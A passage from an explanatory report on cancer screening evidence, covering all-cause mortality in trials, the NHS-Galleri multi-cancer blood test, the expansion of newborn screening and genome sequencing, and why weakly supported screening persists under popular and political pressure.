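| Lung CT scan | 10 | 0.97 (0.88 to 1.08) | 107 (−286 to 430) |
| Colonoscopy | 10 | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.04) | 37 (−146 to 146) |
| PSA test | 10 | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) | 37 (−37 to 73) |
| Mammography | 13 | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 0 (−190 to 237) |
| Stool test every two years | 15 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) | 0 (−55 to 55) |

Only sigmoidoscopy showed a clear gain, though its margin of error reaches zero. Bretthauer and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests save lives by extending them, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy. They did not call for an end to screening, and said a test could still be worthwhile for its effect on one cancer. Their conclusion does not cover cervical screening, because no trial of it met their requirements.

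Bretthauer and colleagues' estimate that sigmoidoscopy adds 110 days of life is not reliable. They multiplied the length of follow-up by the percentage fall in deaths, and 2% of 15 years is 110 days. But a 2% lower death rate does not give people 2% more life over those 15 years. Their death rates, 0.97 and 0.95 per 100 people a year, imply about three deaths prevented per 1,000 people over 15 years. To raise the average by 110 days, each of those three people would have to gain about 100 years. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, simulated screening and followed every participant until death. They estimated average gains of 15 days for sigmoidoscopy, 32 for mammography and 71 for lung scans.

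This error exaggerates the benefit of the tests that seemed to work, so it does not weaken the criticism of screening. It does not affect the risk ratios, most of which are compatible with no reduction in deaths.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly the gain is distributed. In the lung simulation, the 71 days came from about ten extra years for each person saved from lung cancer and nothing for most of the others. Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, compare screening to seat belts, which people accept as saving lives without expecting them to prevent strokes.

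### How large would a trial have to be?

The main reply to Bretthauer and colleagues is that a trial can hardly ever detect such a small change in total deaths. They acknowledge this themselves, noting that no trial of screening for a single cancer was designed to be large enough. A standard formula gives the size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

People per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

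Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the unscreened and screened groups who die during the trial. Suppose 10% of the unscreened group die, and bowel cancer causes 3.5% of those deaths, as it did on average in the bowel screening trials. If screening cuts bowel cancer deaths by 20%, it cuts total deaths by 0.7%, from 10% of participants to 9.93%. The trial needs about 2.9 million people in each group. If the researchers count only bowel cancer deaths, which fall from 0.35% of participants to 0.28%, they need about 100,000 per group.

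The 70 deaths that screening prevents per 100,000 people are much harder to detect among 10,000 total deaths than among 350 bowel cancer deaths. With 100,000 people in each group, chance typically shifts the difference in total deaths by about 134 and the difference in bowel cancer deaths by about 25. Even if screening worked exactly as assumed, the screened group would have more total deaths about 30% of the time, and closer to half the time in smaller trials. Black and his colleagues found five conflicting results out of 12, which is roughly what chance alone would produce and therefore weak evidence that doctors misrecorded the causes of death.

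*The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a 2026 review, pooled two large trials of PSA screening and found 2.37 more deaths from any cause per 1,000 men invited. The margin of error ran from 4.74 fewer deaths to 11.85 more. The disputed benefit is about two fewer deaths per 1,000, which is too small for this result to confirm or rule out.

Heijnsdijk and colleagues estimated that a trial would need 40,000 people per group for lung screening, 300,000 for breast screening and 600,000 for bowel screening. Their bowel figure is far below 2.9 million partly because a third to a half of their simulated participants died during the follow-up. They also calculated the size at which the expected result would just reach statistical significance, but a real trial of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

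The measured effect on all deaths also depends on how long people are followed. In the lung simulation, screening had prevented 14 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people after 15 years, but only 10 deaths overall, because four of the people it saved from lung cancer had already died of something else. After 45 years everyone in both groups had died, so all-cause mortality was the same, although the screened group had lived longer.

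Lung screening is the exception because the trials enrol heavy smokers, among whom lung cancer causes about a quarter of deaths. In the American NLST trial, 7% fewer people in the CT group had died of any cause after 6.5 years (margin of error 1% to 14%). Part of this reduction was probably due to chance, since a 20% fall in lung cancer deaths should lower total deaths by only about 5%. By 12 years, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

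Stracci and colleagues add that the follow-up in Bretthauer and colleagues' analysis was too short for slow cancers, and that low attendance and testing in the comparison groups diluted the effect. These are fair objections. AGA, the American gastroenterologists' association, gave a weaker reply. It agreed with the American Cancer Society that screening was never really designed to increase longevity, but to reduce premature deaths from cancer. Yet preventing a premature death does lengthen someone's life. If screening lengthened nobody's life, the people it saved from cancer would have died just as early from something else.

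### Did deaths from other causes rise?

If screening prevents cancer deaths but does not lengthen lives, deaths from other causes must rise to make up the difference. Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, looked for that rise. They used the same trials as Bretthauer and colleagues, corrected several problems in the data, and excluded deaths from the cancer each trial screened for. Across 17 trials with 1,305,924 participants, deaths from other causes were 0.2% higher in the screened groups, with a margin of error from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher.

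This approach gives a much clearer answer than comparing total deaths for each screening test separately, because it pools all the trials and checks only for hidden harm. The table compares the upper limit of 0.9% with the fall in total deaths expected if screening cuts deaths from its target cancer by 20%.

| Cancer | Share of deaths in unscreened groups | Expected fall in all deaths | Larger than 0.9%? |
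|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 3.5% | 0.7% | No |
| Prostate | 4.0% | 0.8% | No |
| Breast | 8.2% | 1.6% | Yes |
| Lung | 25.6% | 5.1% | Yes |

Breast and lung screening would still save lives overall even with the largest plausible rise in deaths from other causes. For colorectal and prostate screening, a 0.9% rise could cancel the benefit, so these figures alone do not prove that either saves lives overall.

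The result for breast and lung screening is also less secure than the table suggests. About two thirds of the deaths from other causes occurred in the colorectal trials and fewer than 1% in the trials of lung scans. In the lung trials alone, deaths from other causes were about 5% higher with screening (margin of error 4% lower to 15% higher). In the two mammography trials, they were 1% higher (2% lower to 5% higher). The argument therefore assumes that follow-up after a lung scan or mammogram is not much deadlier than after a stool test. Lei and colleagues acknowledge combining different kinds of screening as a weakness. But an earlier analysis of the mammography trials, *Is there excess mortality in women screened with mammography*, found that deaths from causes other than breast cancer were unchanged after 13 years.

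Counting harms directly helps when mortality statistics can't settle the question. In the bowel example, screening prevents 70 deaths per 100,000 people, whereas colonoscopy kills 3 to 7 per 100,000 examined. Follow-up would have to be many times deadlier than observed to cancel the benefit. In the European PSA trial, screening led to 27 extra diagnoses for every two prostate cancer deaths prevented. To cancel that benefit, treatment would have to kill about one in 13 of the extra patients, an extraordinary death rate for treating early prostate cancer. Treatment could still leave many of them incontinent or impotent, and neither way of counting deaths includes those harms.

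Requiring a fall in all-cause mortality would therefore rule out nearly every cancer screening programme, including good ones, because the trial needed to show one would be impossibly large. But if other deaths were ignored, a dangerous treatment could go unnoticed. It is better to report both, using deaths from the disease to measure the benefit and deaths from other causes to check for harm. Black and his colleagues recommended this in 2002, and Stracci and colleagues, who defend screening, also see all-cause mortality as a useful check.

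### Can researchers measure something sooner than deaths?

Even a trial that counts only cancer deaths can take 15 years, so some researchers want to use a surrogate endpoint, such as the cancer stage measured in the WISDOM trial of breast screening. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) say in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* that the surrogate must be available before the death counts are, that it must predict deaths counted from the start of the trial, and that screening must prevent deaths by changing it.

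The leading candidate to substitute for deaths as a measure of screening is the number of people whose cancer has reached a late stage by the time doctors find it, which should fall if early detection works. The number of early-stage cancers is unsuitable because overdiagnosis raises it without saving anyone. But even a fall in late-stage diagnoses may not mean fewer deaths. In the British ovarian trial, the blood-test strategy led to 25% fewer stage IV diagnoses but no measurable reduction in deaths.

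Proving that a surrogate works is slow because researchers need several trials that measured both the surrogate and deaths. By then, they have little need for a surrogate. The proof also applies only to the kind of screening test used in those trials. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, a 2025 review, reports no consensus on whether or how to use late-stage cancer to predict deaths.

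Blood tests that look for tumour DNA may pick out small cancers that are already beyond cure, because aggressive tumours shed more DNA. Finding these cancers early would change the recorded stage but not the date of death.

Sasieni, Swanton and Neal (2025), in *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, accepted this risk when they chose late-stage cancer as the main endpoint for a trial of such a test. They argued that falls in advanced cancer had accompanied falls in deaths in most earlier screening trials. They also stressed the harm of delay, estimating that England would have prevented some 20,000 deaths if it had started its national stool-testing programme for bowel cancer ten years earlier. Two trials had shown in 1996 that the tests reduced deaths from the disease, but the programme did not start until 2006. This example supports acting faster on good evidence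 more than it supports using surrogate endpoints, because the trials had already counted deaths when the ten-year delay began.

### An accurate test that missed its target

The trial, NHS-Galleri, enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England. They gave blood up to three times, a year apart. A laboratory tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest, and only people with a positive result learned which group they were in. The Galleri test looks for chemical patterns on fragments of tumour DNA and predicts which organ they came from. GRAIL, the American company that makes the test, funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with a British trials unit.

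In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report a specificity of 99.55%, meaning the test rarely gave a positive result to people without cancer. Of 1,801 positive results, 937 were correct, a positive predictive value of 52%. The first organ the test predicted was right for 87% of those cancers. Its sensitivity was much lower, as it flagged 31% of the people diagnosed with cancer within a year of a test.

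*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, September 2026) reports the main results. The table covers 12 cancer types, chosen in advance, that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The stage III and stage IV figures do not quite add up to the combined figure because the researchers used slightly different rules for counting people with more than one diagnosis.

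| | Tested group | Comparison group | Ratio (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71,122 | 71,128 | – |
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | – |
| Stage IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Stage III or IV, the main endpoint | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |

The researchers had expected about 20% fewer late-stage cancers. They found 3% more, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 8%. A test can therefore fail to reduce late-stage disease over three years even when about half the people it flags have cancer, a far higher share than for the first scans in the American lung trial.

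### What does the fall in stage IV cancer mean?

Sasieni and colleagues see the stage IV result as a possible sign of benefit. On their account, the test found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. Patients generally survive longer at stage III. The first round also uncovered a backlog of hidden cancers, including some that would have surfaced at a late stage only after the trial ended. That would explain why late-stage diagnoses were 19% higher in the tested group in the first round but 5% lower in the second and 12% lower in the third, though each difference could be due to chance. Stage IV diagnoses fell further with each round and were 26% lower in the third. Emergency diagnoses tend to have worse outcomes, and the tested group had fewer of them over the whole trial (225, compared with 286 in the other group).

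Sceptics see a failed trial and a favourable number picked out afterwards. Mackenzie (2026), in *Scientists were excited about a blood test for many cancers*, described the trial as a failure in June, before the full results appeared. The researchers had agreed in advance to stop formal testing if the main endpoint showed no effect, so the stage IV figure can suggest a benefit but not establish one. Its margin of error also reaches 1.00, meaning no difference. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that, according to an editorial published with the results, the test is not ready for population-wide screening.

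The improvement over successive rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cancer found in the first round cannot appear again in the second. Early detection therefore lowers the later figures even if it helps nobody. The total over all three rounds avoids this problem, and it shows no fall in late-stage cancer. The drop in stage IV cancer is harder to dismiss, because it began in the first round without an initial excess. But if doctors find a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV and the patient still dies on the same day, the earlier diagnosis has only added lead time, as may have happened in the ovarian trial.

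The present evidence gives health services no good reason to offer the test to everyone, although it may still prove to prevent some deaths. The harms are also uncertain. Fewer than 1% of participants reported harm related to the trial, and none of it was serious, but the researchers recorded harm systematically only until they referred someone to hospital. They have not yet reported complications among the people investigated after the 864 false positives, and they do not yet know how many of the extra early cancers were overdiagnosed.

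The researchers plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits, which took place in 2024. The trial was not designed to be large enough to detect a difference in all cancer deaths, so Sasieni and colleagues plan to test the stored blood of people in the comparison group who died of cancer, and to compare only the deaths of people with a positive sample. People with negative results never learned which group they were in, so the test cannot have changed their care, and any difference in deaths among them is due to chance. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the deaths that the test could not have prevented, which makes a small benefit easier to detect.

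## Why did newborn screening expand beyond conditions with proven treatments?

Like the Galleri test, modern newborn screening looks for many diseases in one blood sample. It began with a single disorder, phenylketonuria (PKU). Babies with PKU cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, so it builds up and damages the brain. A low-phenylalanine diet started soon after birth prevents the damage. The first blood test for PKU dates from 1961, and American states began testing newborns during the 1960s and 1970s, using a few drops of blood from the heel.

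PKU fits the classic principles very well. The damage is severe and permanent, but the baby looks healthy at birth and can be treated with a diet. A false alarm means more tests and an anxious wait, but no operation. Even so, *Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics* (Currier, 2022) describes decades of refinement. Doctors learned to recognise babies with a milder rise in phenylalanine, who don't need such a strict diet, and laboratories reduced false alarms by comparing phenylalanine with tyrosine, a related substance.

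American programmes test babies without formal parental consent, although some states let parents opt out. Currier argues that only a serious, urgent and treatable disease can justify this. If a delay of weeks would cause irreparable harm, nearly all parents would agree to the test if asked. The argument is strong for PKU, but weaker for diseases that lack one of these three features.

### One test for dozens of disorders

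*The case for long-read sequencing for the future of genomic newborn screening* (Berger, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) attributes the largest expansion of newborn screening so far to tandem mass spectrometry, which sorts the molecules in a sample by mass. With this method, a laboratory can measure dozens of substances in one dried blood spot and look for a different disorder in each pattern. Health departments had previously needed to justify the expense of each new test, but now they often had to justify ignoring a disorder that the laboratory could already detect.

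Adding a disorder to the screening run costs little, but following up the results is no cheaper than before. Each added disorder also brings more false alarms, as adding tests to any blood panel does.

American states responded differently, so babies' chances of diagnosis depended on where they were born. In 2001 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration hired the American College of Medical Genetics to draw up a standard panel. In January 2005 the college recommended that every state screen for 29 core conditions. It also listed 25 secondary conditions that laboratories could detect while looking for the core ones. *The UK National Screening Committee, the newborn genomes programme* explains that the secondary conditions had scored too low and needed more research. The milder rise in phenylalanine was on the secondary list because a test for PKU also detects it.

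The college had surveyed experts and others with an interest in newborn screening, and scored each condition on the disease, the test and the treatment. Critics objected that it should have systematically reviewed the evidence instead of relying on opinions. Because the points were added together, a good test could also make up for a doubtful treatment, and tests that could detect several conditions at once earned extra points. Defenders could reply that many of these diseases are too rare for large trials. That is a reason to accept other kinds of evidence, but the score still shouldn't have counted convenience for the laboratory as a benefit to the baby.

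A federal advisory committee unanimously backed the panel in 2005, but the government did not adopt it until 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Heritable Disorders in Newborns and Children (ACHDNC)* (2025). Officials had first waited for a report from the President's Council on Bioethics, which defended the classic principles and opposed compulsory screening for untreatable conditions. In the meantime, Congress told the committee to base its recommendations on systematic reviews and to include secondary conditions that laboratory methods might reveal. Congress thus accepted that technology would partly determine what programmes looked for.

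The committee later sent promising nominations to outside reviewers and rated the balance of benefit and harm separately from states' readiness to screen. This improved on a single score, because a convenient test could no longer make up for a treatment that didn't help.

### Krabbe disease and spinal muscular atrophy

New York began screening for Krabbe disease in 2006, after parents pressed for it and the legislature required it. The disease destroys the insulation around nerves. Babies with the infantile form become irritable and stiff, lose their sight and usually die before the age of two. The only treatment is a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, which must happen in the first 30 to 45 days of life.

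Over eight years, the state tested about two million babies and referred 348 for further investigation. Five had the early infantile form. Four of them had transplants, and two died of complications. *Genotype and phenotype classification of 29 patients affected by Krabbe disease* reports that the two survivors had severe delays in development and movement. The fifth child's family declined the transplant, and the child died.

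Specialists eventually judged 203 of the 348 babies to be at no risk and 92 at low risk. Another 46 had no symptoms but were at moderate or high risk of falling ill. *Clinical outcomes of children with abnormal newborn screening results for Krabbe disease* (Wasserstein, Andriola and colleagues, 2016) concluded that New York's experience raised questions about the risks, benefits and practicality of screening. Five cases are too few to measure the value of a transplant, but parents had to make an irreversible choice on that evidence within weeks.

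Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is another inherited disease, in which nerve cells in the spinal cord die and the muscles waste away. It affects roughly 1 in 10,000 to 15,000 children. Without treatment, babies with the most common severe form never learn to sit unaided. The United States approved the first effective drug in December 2016, and SMA was added to the national panel in July 2018. Hale, Ojodu and Singh (2021) report in *Landscape of Spinal Muscular Atrophy Newborn Screening in the United States* that 34 state programmes were screening for SMA by June 2021.

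Utah was the first state to screen all its newborns for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA). The table compares New York's early results for Krabbe disease with Utah's SMA figures from *A Five-Year Review of Newborn Screening for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Wong, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024).

| | Krabbe disease, New York, first eight years | SMA, Utah, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Babies tested | about 2 million | 239,844 |
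| Babies with a positive result | 348 | 14 |
| Confirmed cases | 5 (early infantile form) | 13 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.4% | 93% |
| Confirmed cases per 100,000 babies | 0.25 | 5.4 |

The treatments differed even more than the tests. *Neurological assessment of newborns with spinal muscular atrophy identified through neonatal screening* reports that in a study of 25 babies who received the drug nusinersen before they had symptoms, about 90% learned to sit and walk at the usual ages. The study had no untreated comparison group, and some babies would have had milder disease even without treatment. *Systematic Review of Presymptomatic Treatment for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* found that babies with a genetic type that usually causes severe disease had some delays, and some needed help with breathing or feeding. But the treated babies did so much better than is usual in the untreated disease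 that the study's weaknesses can't explain the difference.

### Who benefits from an early diagnosis?

Supporters of wider panels argue that a diagnosis can be valuable even when doctors cannot offer a good treatment. Families of children with rare diseases often spend years going from one specialist to another. For example, most children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys the muscles, are not diagnosed until they are four or five.

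Parents may also want a diagnosis before they have another child. Krabbe disease and SMA are recessive, so a child usually has to inherit a faulty gene from each parent, and each later child has a one in four chance of having the disease. If the first child's diagnosis takes years, the couple may already have a second affected child.

Researchers benefit too, because a trial of early treatment needs babies who do not yet have symptoms. *The NBGENS project protocol* describes BeginNGS, an international plan for sequencing newborns' genomes, as partly a way to develop treatments for rare diseases faster.

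The objection is that much of this benefit goes to people other than the baby. A faster diagnosis may spare the child some unnecessary tests, but information for the next pregnancy helps the parents, and recruitment to research may help only future patients. Yet the child bears the risks of follow-up and may grow up as a patient.

In 2016 the American panel added X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy (X-ALD), a disease that can destroy boys' brains in childhood. The panel covers both sexes, although girls with the gene rarely have symptoms before adulthood, if ever. Currier observes that boys receive nearly all the benefit while girls bear most of the burden. Supporters reply that a girl's result can lead doctors to an affected brother or uncle. This helps the relative, but it doesn't make the test worthwhile for her. Testing girls is therefore hard to justify under Stephen John's principle of judging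 a policy by each person's prospects. The Dutch programme screens only boys for the disease, and its laboratory counts X chromosomes to avoid relying on the sex written on the card.

Many affected families disagree. In *Family Attitudes regarding Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, 165 of 170 respondents wanted every American state to screen for the disease. Their experience deserves weight, especially on the harm of a late diagnosis. But 138 had a relative diagnosed after symptoms appeared, and only 20 had learned of the disease through newborn screening. The survey covered families affected by Krabbe disease, so it provides little evidence about parents who went through a false alarm.

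These wider benefits are good reasons to offer a test to parents who want it, but much weaker reasons to test a baby without asking the parents. For X-ALD, Currier suggests a paediatrician could offer the test somewhat later, when parents have had time to think.

### Results that nobody can interpret

Before screening, doctors knew Krabbe disease mainly from patients who had fallen ill. Screening in New York then found many healthy babies with low levels of the relevant enzyme and unfamiliar versions of its gene. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* (Matern, Basheeruddin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a public database lists more than 1,200 variants of this gene, fewer than 30% of which have a known significance. For the 46 children left at moderate or high risk, doctors could recommend monitoring but could not tell the parents whether the disease would ever appear.

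Even a certain diagnosis can leave parents without useful advice. The United States added Pompe disease, which weakens the muscles, to its newborn screening panel in 2013. Only about 28% of cases begin in infancy. For the rest, Currier reports that there is no agreement on which tests to do, which treatments to consider or when to start them. He compares screening these babies to enrolling them in a clinical trial without consent.

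Laboratories can avoid some of this uncertainty by narrowing what they test for or report. SMA screening checks only for the deletion that accounts for about 95% of cases and ignores rarer mutations. For Krabbe disease, researchers found that babies with the infantile form have very high blood levels of a substance called psychosine. Matern and colleagues modelled what would have happened in seven states if laboratories had reported only babies with both low enzyme activity and raised psychosine. A moderate psychosine cut-off would have removed every false positive except two caused by a laboratory error, without missing an infantile case.

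A strict cut-off can miss children whose symptoms begin between the ages of one and three, some of whom might benefit from a transplant. Matern and colleagues found that several states kept reporting babies who didn't meet the cut-off. One reason was that officials feared missing any case, even one that would begin in adulthood, though finding every case is a poor aim for a programme that exists to treat infants.

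Psychosine testing changed the national decision. It largely solved the problem of false alarms, though it did not improve the treatment. The federal committee had rejected Krabbe disease in 2009 and again in 2023, the second time on a tied vote. Supporters then proposed reporting only babies with very high psychosine, and by July 2024 the panel included the infantile form on those terms. In the seven states, 10 of 11 children who had transplants were alive when Matern and colleagues collected their figures. Those figures must be incomplete, because two babies had already died after transplants in New York. *Newborn Screening for Lysosomal Disease* also warns that a successful transplant seems to prolong life but does not stop the disease from progressing later.

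### Changes to the American panel since 2025

The US health department abolished the advisory committee in April 2025. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that HRSA would take over its work, saying the committee had been unable to produce new recommendations over the previous two years. That criticism seems inconsistent with the addition of infantile Krabbe disease by July 2024, although others had also complained that the process was slow and burdensome. The Newborn Screening Coalition, which opposed the closure, pointed out that no comparable body existed to do the committee's work.

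The committee closed before voting on two more conditions it had sent for outside review. These were Duchenne muscular dystrophy and metachromatic leukodystrophy, an inherited disease of the nervous system. HRSA asked for public comments in August and then recommended both. Kennedy approved them on December 16, 2025.

HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Adds Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy, Metachromatic Leukodystrophy to Newborn Screenings* justifies the decision partly on the grounds that approved therapies may slow both diseases. It also cites shorter searches for a diagnosis and better-informed families, but does not estimate the benefit of earlier treatment. Under the new procedure, an independent committee no longer had to vote on whether the benefits outweighed the harms. HRSA did consider evidence reports, however, so the change in procedure does not show that either addition was a mistake.

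States still decide which conditions to screen for. *Newborn screening faces a privacy crossroads* (Clinical Laboratory News, October 2026) reported that disputes over storing and reusing babies' blood spots had stalled long-term renewal of the federal programme.

### Sequencing every newborn's genome

Genome sequencing can test for many more conditions than mass spectrometry because one sample can reveal variants in thousands of genes, though researchers normally analyse only a chosen list. GUARDIAN, a study in New York, began with 255 conditions, of which 156 had established treatments, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *GeneDx reveals new findings from newborn genetic screening study*. It later expanded to more than 460 conditions and had enrolled over 13,000 babies by the time of that report. Of the first 4,000 babies, 3.7% tested positive, mostly for conditions that ordinary newborn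 screening could not detect.

England's Generation Study aims to sequence up to 100,000 newborns and looks for more than 200 rare diseases. UCL's *Generation Study Process and Impact Evaluation* (2025) covers 18,533 children, of whom 65 (0.4%) had a suspected condition. Of those 65, 26 had a confirmed condition, but some of the others may still have been waiting for confirmation, so these figures do not give a reliable predictive value. The rate of suspected conditions is about a tenth of that in New York's study, but the two studies look for different conditions and recruit different populations, so the difference does not show that either is more accurate.

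Parents have mostly responded well. Of the eight who had completed UCL's survey after their baby's diagnosis was confirmed, six would recommend the test and two were unsure. On average, these eight reported mild anxiety, while the 233 parents whose babies had no suspected condition reported minimal anxiety. Eight volunteers are too few to represent affected families.

In the evaluation, children with no suspected condition had up to four times as many outpatient appointments as similar children nationally. Sequencing might have made parents or doctors more watchful, but differences between the families or their hospitals could also explain the gap, because the study did not assign babies at random and recruited half of them from London and the West Midlands.

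UCL estimates that sequencing costs £1,208 per baby, or £963 without recruiting for research. At the lower figure, sequencing the roughly 550,000 babies born in England each year would cost about £530 million. At the rate of diagnosis so far, that comes to nearly £700,000 per confirmed case, and ordinary screening would have found some of those cases anyway.

Results will also be harder to interpret for some families, because genetic databases contain data mostly from people of European ancestry. Babies from other backgrounds are therefore more likely to have a variant of unknown significance. Currier suggests sequencing only genes whose variants reliably predict disease, and only after a detailed discussion with the parents. A shorter list of genes would produce fewer uncertain results, but researchers would learn less about rare diseases.

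As of January 2026, no country required sequencing as the first test for newborns, according to *Integrating the Genomic Revolution into Newborn Screening*. England's health plan nevertheless aims to make newborn sequencing universal by 2035, according to Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone* (2026). UCL expects to finish its analysis of the study in March 2028, when the oldest children in it will be nearly four. They will be too young to show whether early diagnosis helped those whose symptoms would normally begin at school age.

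## Why does screening continue when the evidence is weak?

In 2011 the American PLCO trial reported that screening healthy women for ovarian cancer had not reduced deaths and had led to needless operations. The US Preventive Services Task Force and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised against the screening. *US gynecologists’ estimates and beliefs regarding ovarian cancer screening’s effectiveness* (Wegwarth and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 401 American gynaecologists five years after the trial, in which 57.6% said they still regularly recommended the screening to women at average risk.

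Screening continues partly because some doctors don't know the evidence. When the researchers showed the doctors a short summary of the trial, just over half said it changed their estimates. Among those doctors, the share who correctly put the number of deaths prevented at zero rose from 33% to 77%. The others said the summary didn't change their estimates, although many of their first answers had been wrong. Misleading experience, political pressure, fear of lawsuits and money can also keep a test in use after evidence against it emerges.

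### The popularity paradox

When a scan finds a small cancer and the patient is well ten years after surgery, the patient can't know whether the cancer was dangerous, and has reason to feel grateful either way. More overdiagnosis therefore leads more people to believe that screening saved them. Their stories persuade others to have the test, which leads to more overdiagnosis. Tesser (2023), in *The paradox of popularity in mammography screening and quaternary prevention*, credits the name for this cycle, the "popularity paradox", to Gilbert Welch and to Raffle and Gray.

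In the European PSA trial, screening led to 27 extra diagnoses for every two prostate cancer deaths it prevented. If a more sensitive test doubled the extra diagnoses without preventing more deaths, it would do more harm but also win more supporters, because 54 men instead of 27 could believe it had saved their lives.

Doctors get the same misleading feedback. *Why is prostate cancer screening so common* (Ransohoff, McNaughton Collins and Fowler, 2002) calls PSA testing "a system without negative feedback". Men with normal results thank their doctors for the reassurance, and men with cancer thank them for finding it early. Even a man left impotent and incontinent by surgery may believe that it saved his life.

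Tesser adds that overdiagnosed patients do well and take up much of a cancer specialist's time, so advanced cancers seem rarer even if their number has hardly changed. If screening stopped, a larger share of the remaining patients would be seriously ill, and doctors might think their results had got worse. Tesser found no studies of how doctors perceive this, so the effect on their beliefs is a plausible guess.

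In Taiwan, hospitals promoted lung scans to women, most of whom had never smoked. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (Oke, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of women's lung cancers diagnosed at a late stage fell from 90% to 58%, while the rate of late-stage cancer stayed about the same. The share fell because more early-stage cancers were diagnosed.

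### Survival figures in surveys, speeches and targets

Overdiagnosis can make doctors more enthusiastic about a test by raising survival rates. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 412 American doctors, 76% of whom took better survival as proof that a test saves lives. The survey described two imaginary tests, both with figures taken from prostate cancer. Of the doctors, 69% would definitely recommend the test that raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, but only 23% would definitely recommend the one that cut deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people.

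The size of the numbers may explain some of the gap, because a rise of 31 percentage points looks more impressive than 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000. But it can't explain why 62% of the doctors said they were more likely to recommend the second test after the researchers told them it also raised cancer diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000. That increase could be a sign of overdiagnosis.

Politicians use survival figures too. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, who was running for US president, said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States but only 44% in England "under socialized medicine". *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the difference to screening, which was widespread in the United States but not in Britain. Such comparisons can be badly misleading. For thyroid cancer, Oke and colleagues put five-year survival at 98% in the United States and 87%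 in Britain, yet the death rate is lower in Britain, at 2.4 per million people compared with 3.0 in the United States.

During South Korea's surge in thyroid diagnoses, a website promoting medical tourism advertised "the highest thyroid cancer survival rate in the world". In 2019 Britain's government set targets for the NHS to diagnose 75% of cancers early by 2028, up from about 50%, and for 55,000 more people a year to survive cancer for at least five years. Oke and colleagues point out that the NHS could meet both targets without preventing any deaths. South Korea diagnosed more than 40,000 people with thyroid cancer in 2011, nearly all of whom would survive for five years. Britain could therefore get most of the way to its second target by screening for thyroid cancer.

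### When politicians overrule a panel

In January 1997 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending mammograms to every woman in her forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. Senator Olympia Snowe responded with a resolution urging the National Cancer Institute's advisory board to consider recommending them. Epidemiology Monitor quotes her as insisting that "good science dictates that mammography for women in their forties saves lives". The Senate passed the resolution 98 to 0.

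The advisory board then voted 17 to 1 for screening women in their forties, and the institute adopted that policy. Kay Dickersin, an epidemiologist who had survived breast cancer, cast the only vote against. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Faced Pressure From Congress, HHS, White House, On Mammography Statement* (1997) describes open attempts to dictate the wording of the recommendation.

The National Cancer Institute explained that the board had considered updated trial results, whereas Epidemiology Monitor reported that it had reviewed no new data. The updated results had come out since the institute's previous decision in 1993, but the panel had already heard them in January, so both accounts can be right. The board therefore reached a different conclusion than the panel did from the same evidence.

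The senators may have been right about the science, since pooled trials now suggest a small benefit for women in their forties. But the panel had asked whether the benefit justified recommending mammograms to all of them, and the Senate vote added no evidence on that question.

In November 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties, and advised women aged 50 to 74 to have one every two years. *Against conventional wisdom* describes a "torrent of criticism" and suggests that the advice caused trouble mainly because it differed from what women had heard for years. Within weeks the Task Force changed its wording for women in their forties from a recommendation "against routine screening" to a statement that the decision "should be an individual one", according to *Impact of the 2009 US Preventive Services Task Force Guidelines*.

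British campaigners put similar pressure on the UK National Screening Committee over its narrow recommendation on PSA screening. Prostate Cancer Research's *Screening Update* (2026) reports that over two years more than 300,000 people signed petitions and more than 250 MPs backed reform. Former prime minister David Cameron, who has had prostate cancer, urged the government to reject the advice. Ministers accepted it anyway, and the health secretary, James Murray, said he was "following the science", according to Manx Radio.

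The campaigners did win money for research. According to Prostate Cancer Research's *Government Responds to Screening Advice*, the government promised up to £18 million so that all eligible Black men can join the second stage of the TRANSFORM trial, if the first stage succeeds. This was a better response than the American one in 1997, because a trial can show whether the campaigners are right.

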